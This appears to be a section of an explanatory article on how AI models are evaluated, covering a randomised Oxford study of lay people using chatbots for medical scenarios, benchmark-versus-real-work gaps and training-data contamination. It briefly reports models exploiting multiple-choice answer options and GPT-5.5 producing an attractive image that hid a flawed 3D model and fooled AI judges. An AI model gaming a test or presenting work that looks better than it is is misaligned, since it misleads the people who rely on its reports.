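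Comparisons within the hidden test are more useful. HLLM kept its lead over TASTE. Only two of the nine general models beat HLLM in the top ten, and a difference of 13 to 9 could easily be due to chance. In the top 100, all nine beat it, and DeepSeek-V3 found about twice as many pages as HLLM. This is direct evidence that a general model can transfer to a new platform better than a specialised one, although even DeepSeek-V3 failed in 96% of sessions.

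The test is also harder than real use. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers replaced every page with the most similar other page in a public collection. In one case, the third volume of a music textbook replaced the first. A system that correctly predicted the volunteer's real choice could still have failed to predict the substitute.

The advantage of pretraining also depended on having enough local data to adapt the model. HLLM had the best average score across five public datasets. But on the smallest, with 254 users of Amazon beauty products, it ranked the right product in the top ten for only 2 of 253 test cases, compared with 40 for STAMP, a recommender without a language model. He and colleagues attribute this to having too little training data to tune a model with billions of parameters. A small shop with little data could have the same problem.

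### Medical advice with and without a user

A language model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at Oxford that tested this with 1,298 adults living in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

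Each participant received a scenario and had to say what the problem might be and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, usually an internet search. All three models were first released in spring 2024. The study collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

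| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as people with a chatbot, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group named a relevant condition over 40% of the time.

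Accuracy fell both during the conversations and between the conversations and the participants' final answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, a drop of about 26 percentage points. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, and only 7 of those added more symptoms later. Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were not very good at selecting the correct ones. Their shorter lists also had fewer chances to include a relevant condition, which accounts for some of the drop.

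This is a kind of measurement shift. The illness is the same in both tests, but a doctor writes the input in one and an untrained user writes it in the other. Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two participants given the same scenario, bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

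The two usual cheap tests, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In some cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario where under 20% of its users succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

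The study's main weakness is that its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people might use a chatbot differently for their own health. Someone in pain knows more about their symptoms than a paragraph can convey, but may be too frightened to describe them well.

### Errors of context

Some of the advice would have been reasonable somewhere else. Bean and colleagues found a conversation in which the model gave a participant in the UK both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number. In other conversations, a model built its answer around one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In these cases, the models applied general knowledge to the wrong situation. A language model can take local facts into account, but often only if the user knows which ones to mention.

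Doctors solve this problem by asking questions. Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots for patients will need similar skills, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related argument that most tests begin after someone has turned a vague worry into a clear medical description. In an old outpatient study it cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases, so a test that supplies the history leaves much of the diagnostic work untested.

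Extra context can also make advice worse. Relatives' opinions can't affect a risk formula that has no input for them, but they can affect a general-purpose model's recommendations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, tested OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions. When the case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommendations in borderline cases were far more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), usually towards less urgent care.

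### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI told CNA that its current models are significantly better at health questions than GPT-4o, which it has since retired. The current models very likely do have better medical knowledge. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a 2026 study in which all 21 models tested, including GPT-5, reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But those models received well-organised case details, as the Oxford models did when tested alone.

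Models do worse when they have to gather the information themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians asked roughly 40% fewer questions but diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models. The study also found that most of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions came from exploiting the answer options. In 120 video consultations described in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a newer system came closer to matching physicians. Its lists of possible diagnoses scored 73%, compared with 84% for those of primary care physicians.

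The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In one test, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the model had to choose from four lettered options and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. So the 52% is a doubtful estimate of how often the service fails real users. The objection doesn't apply to the Oxford study, where people could type whatever they liked.

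A model's usefulness also depends on who uses it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised crossover study in which 101 American physicians made better decisions about patient care with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI. Physicians know which details to supply and can recognise a bad suggestion, so the study doesn't show that patients would benefit as much from using the model themselves.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but if the true rate of safety stops were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98 conversations. The physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

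None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison between members of the public with and without a chatbot. The closest match, described in Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, is a trial with 6,360 participants that compared a language model with an ordinary internet search from April to July 2025. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author of the Oxford study writes that tests of newer models suggest the same problems remain. That is plausible, but the gap with 2026 models could be quite different in size from the one measured in 2024.

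### Benchmark scores and real work

Companies often choose a general-purpose model by its scores on public benchmarks, as a hospital might choose a risk model by its published AUROC. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and has compared that index with how well models perform tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics.

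*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on these tasks with 65% each. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared their successors, which were roughly equal on the index. On the work tasks, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

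A gap of 17 points is large enough to affect which model a company should buy, and the index did not show it. But the gap rests on few tasks. The October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a model could gain an 18-point lead by getting full marks on two tasks where its rival got none. The result also comes from one research organisation, and a law firm might find a smaller gap or the opposite order.

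Epoch graded the work by hand, which is slow, but automatic grading can go badly wrong. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the index's developers tried using AI judges, the judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive image, but its 3D model was flawed, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

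### When the training data contain the test

General models have a further problem that a hospital's own risk model usually doesn't. Their training data may include the test questions and answers. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but a fifth of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 76\%$$

and appear better than a rival that can answer 74% of new questions and has seen none of the test. This is leakage, but it is unusually hard to detect because companies seldom publish their training data. It also blurs the meaning of external validation. Cases from a distant hospital are not new to a model that learned from published reports about them. Even without the exact questions, developers can train a model on similar ones, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT.

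One response is to keep the answers secret. The 87 million pages in the ORBIT test were public, so the language models may well have trained on some of them, but they had to predict the order of pages in each volunteer's session, which was not public. However, developers can still gradually tune their models to a hidden test, as with WILDS, and outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Such checks are needed. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

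The other response is to write new questions, as the Oxford doctors did, or to use fresh work, such as a report nobody has written yet. Models can be trained on a new test as soon as it is published, so someone has to keep paying for replacements.

In the Oxford study, the main problem was that success fell from 94.9% when the models worked alone to under 34.5% when people used them. Both conditions used the same ten scenarios, so contamination can't explain the drop. A secret, newly written medical exam wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the models would still have scored high on it.
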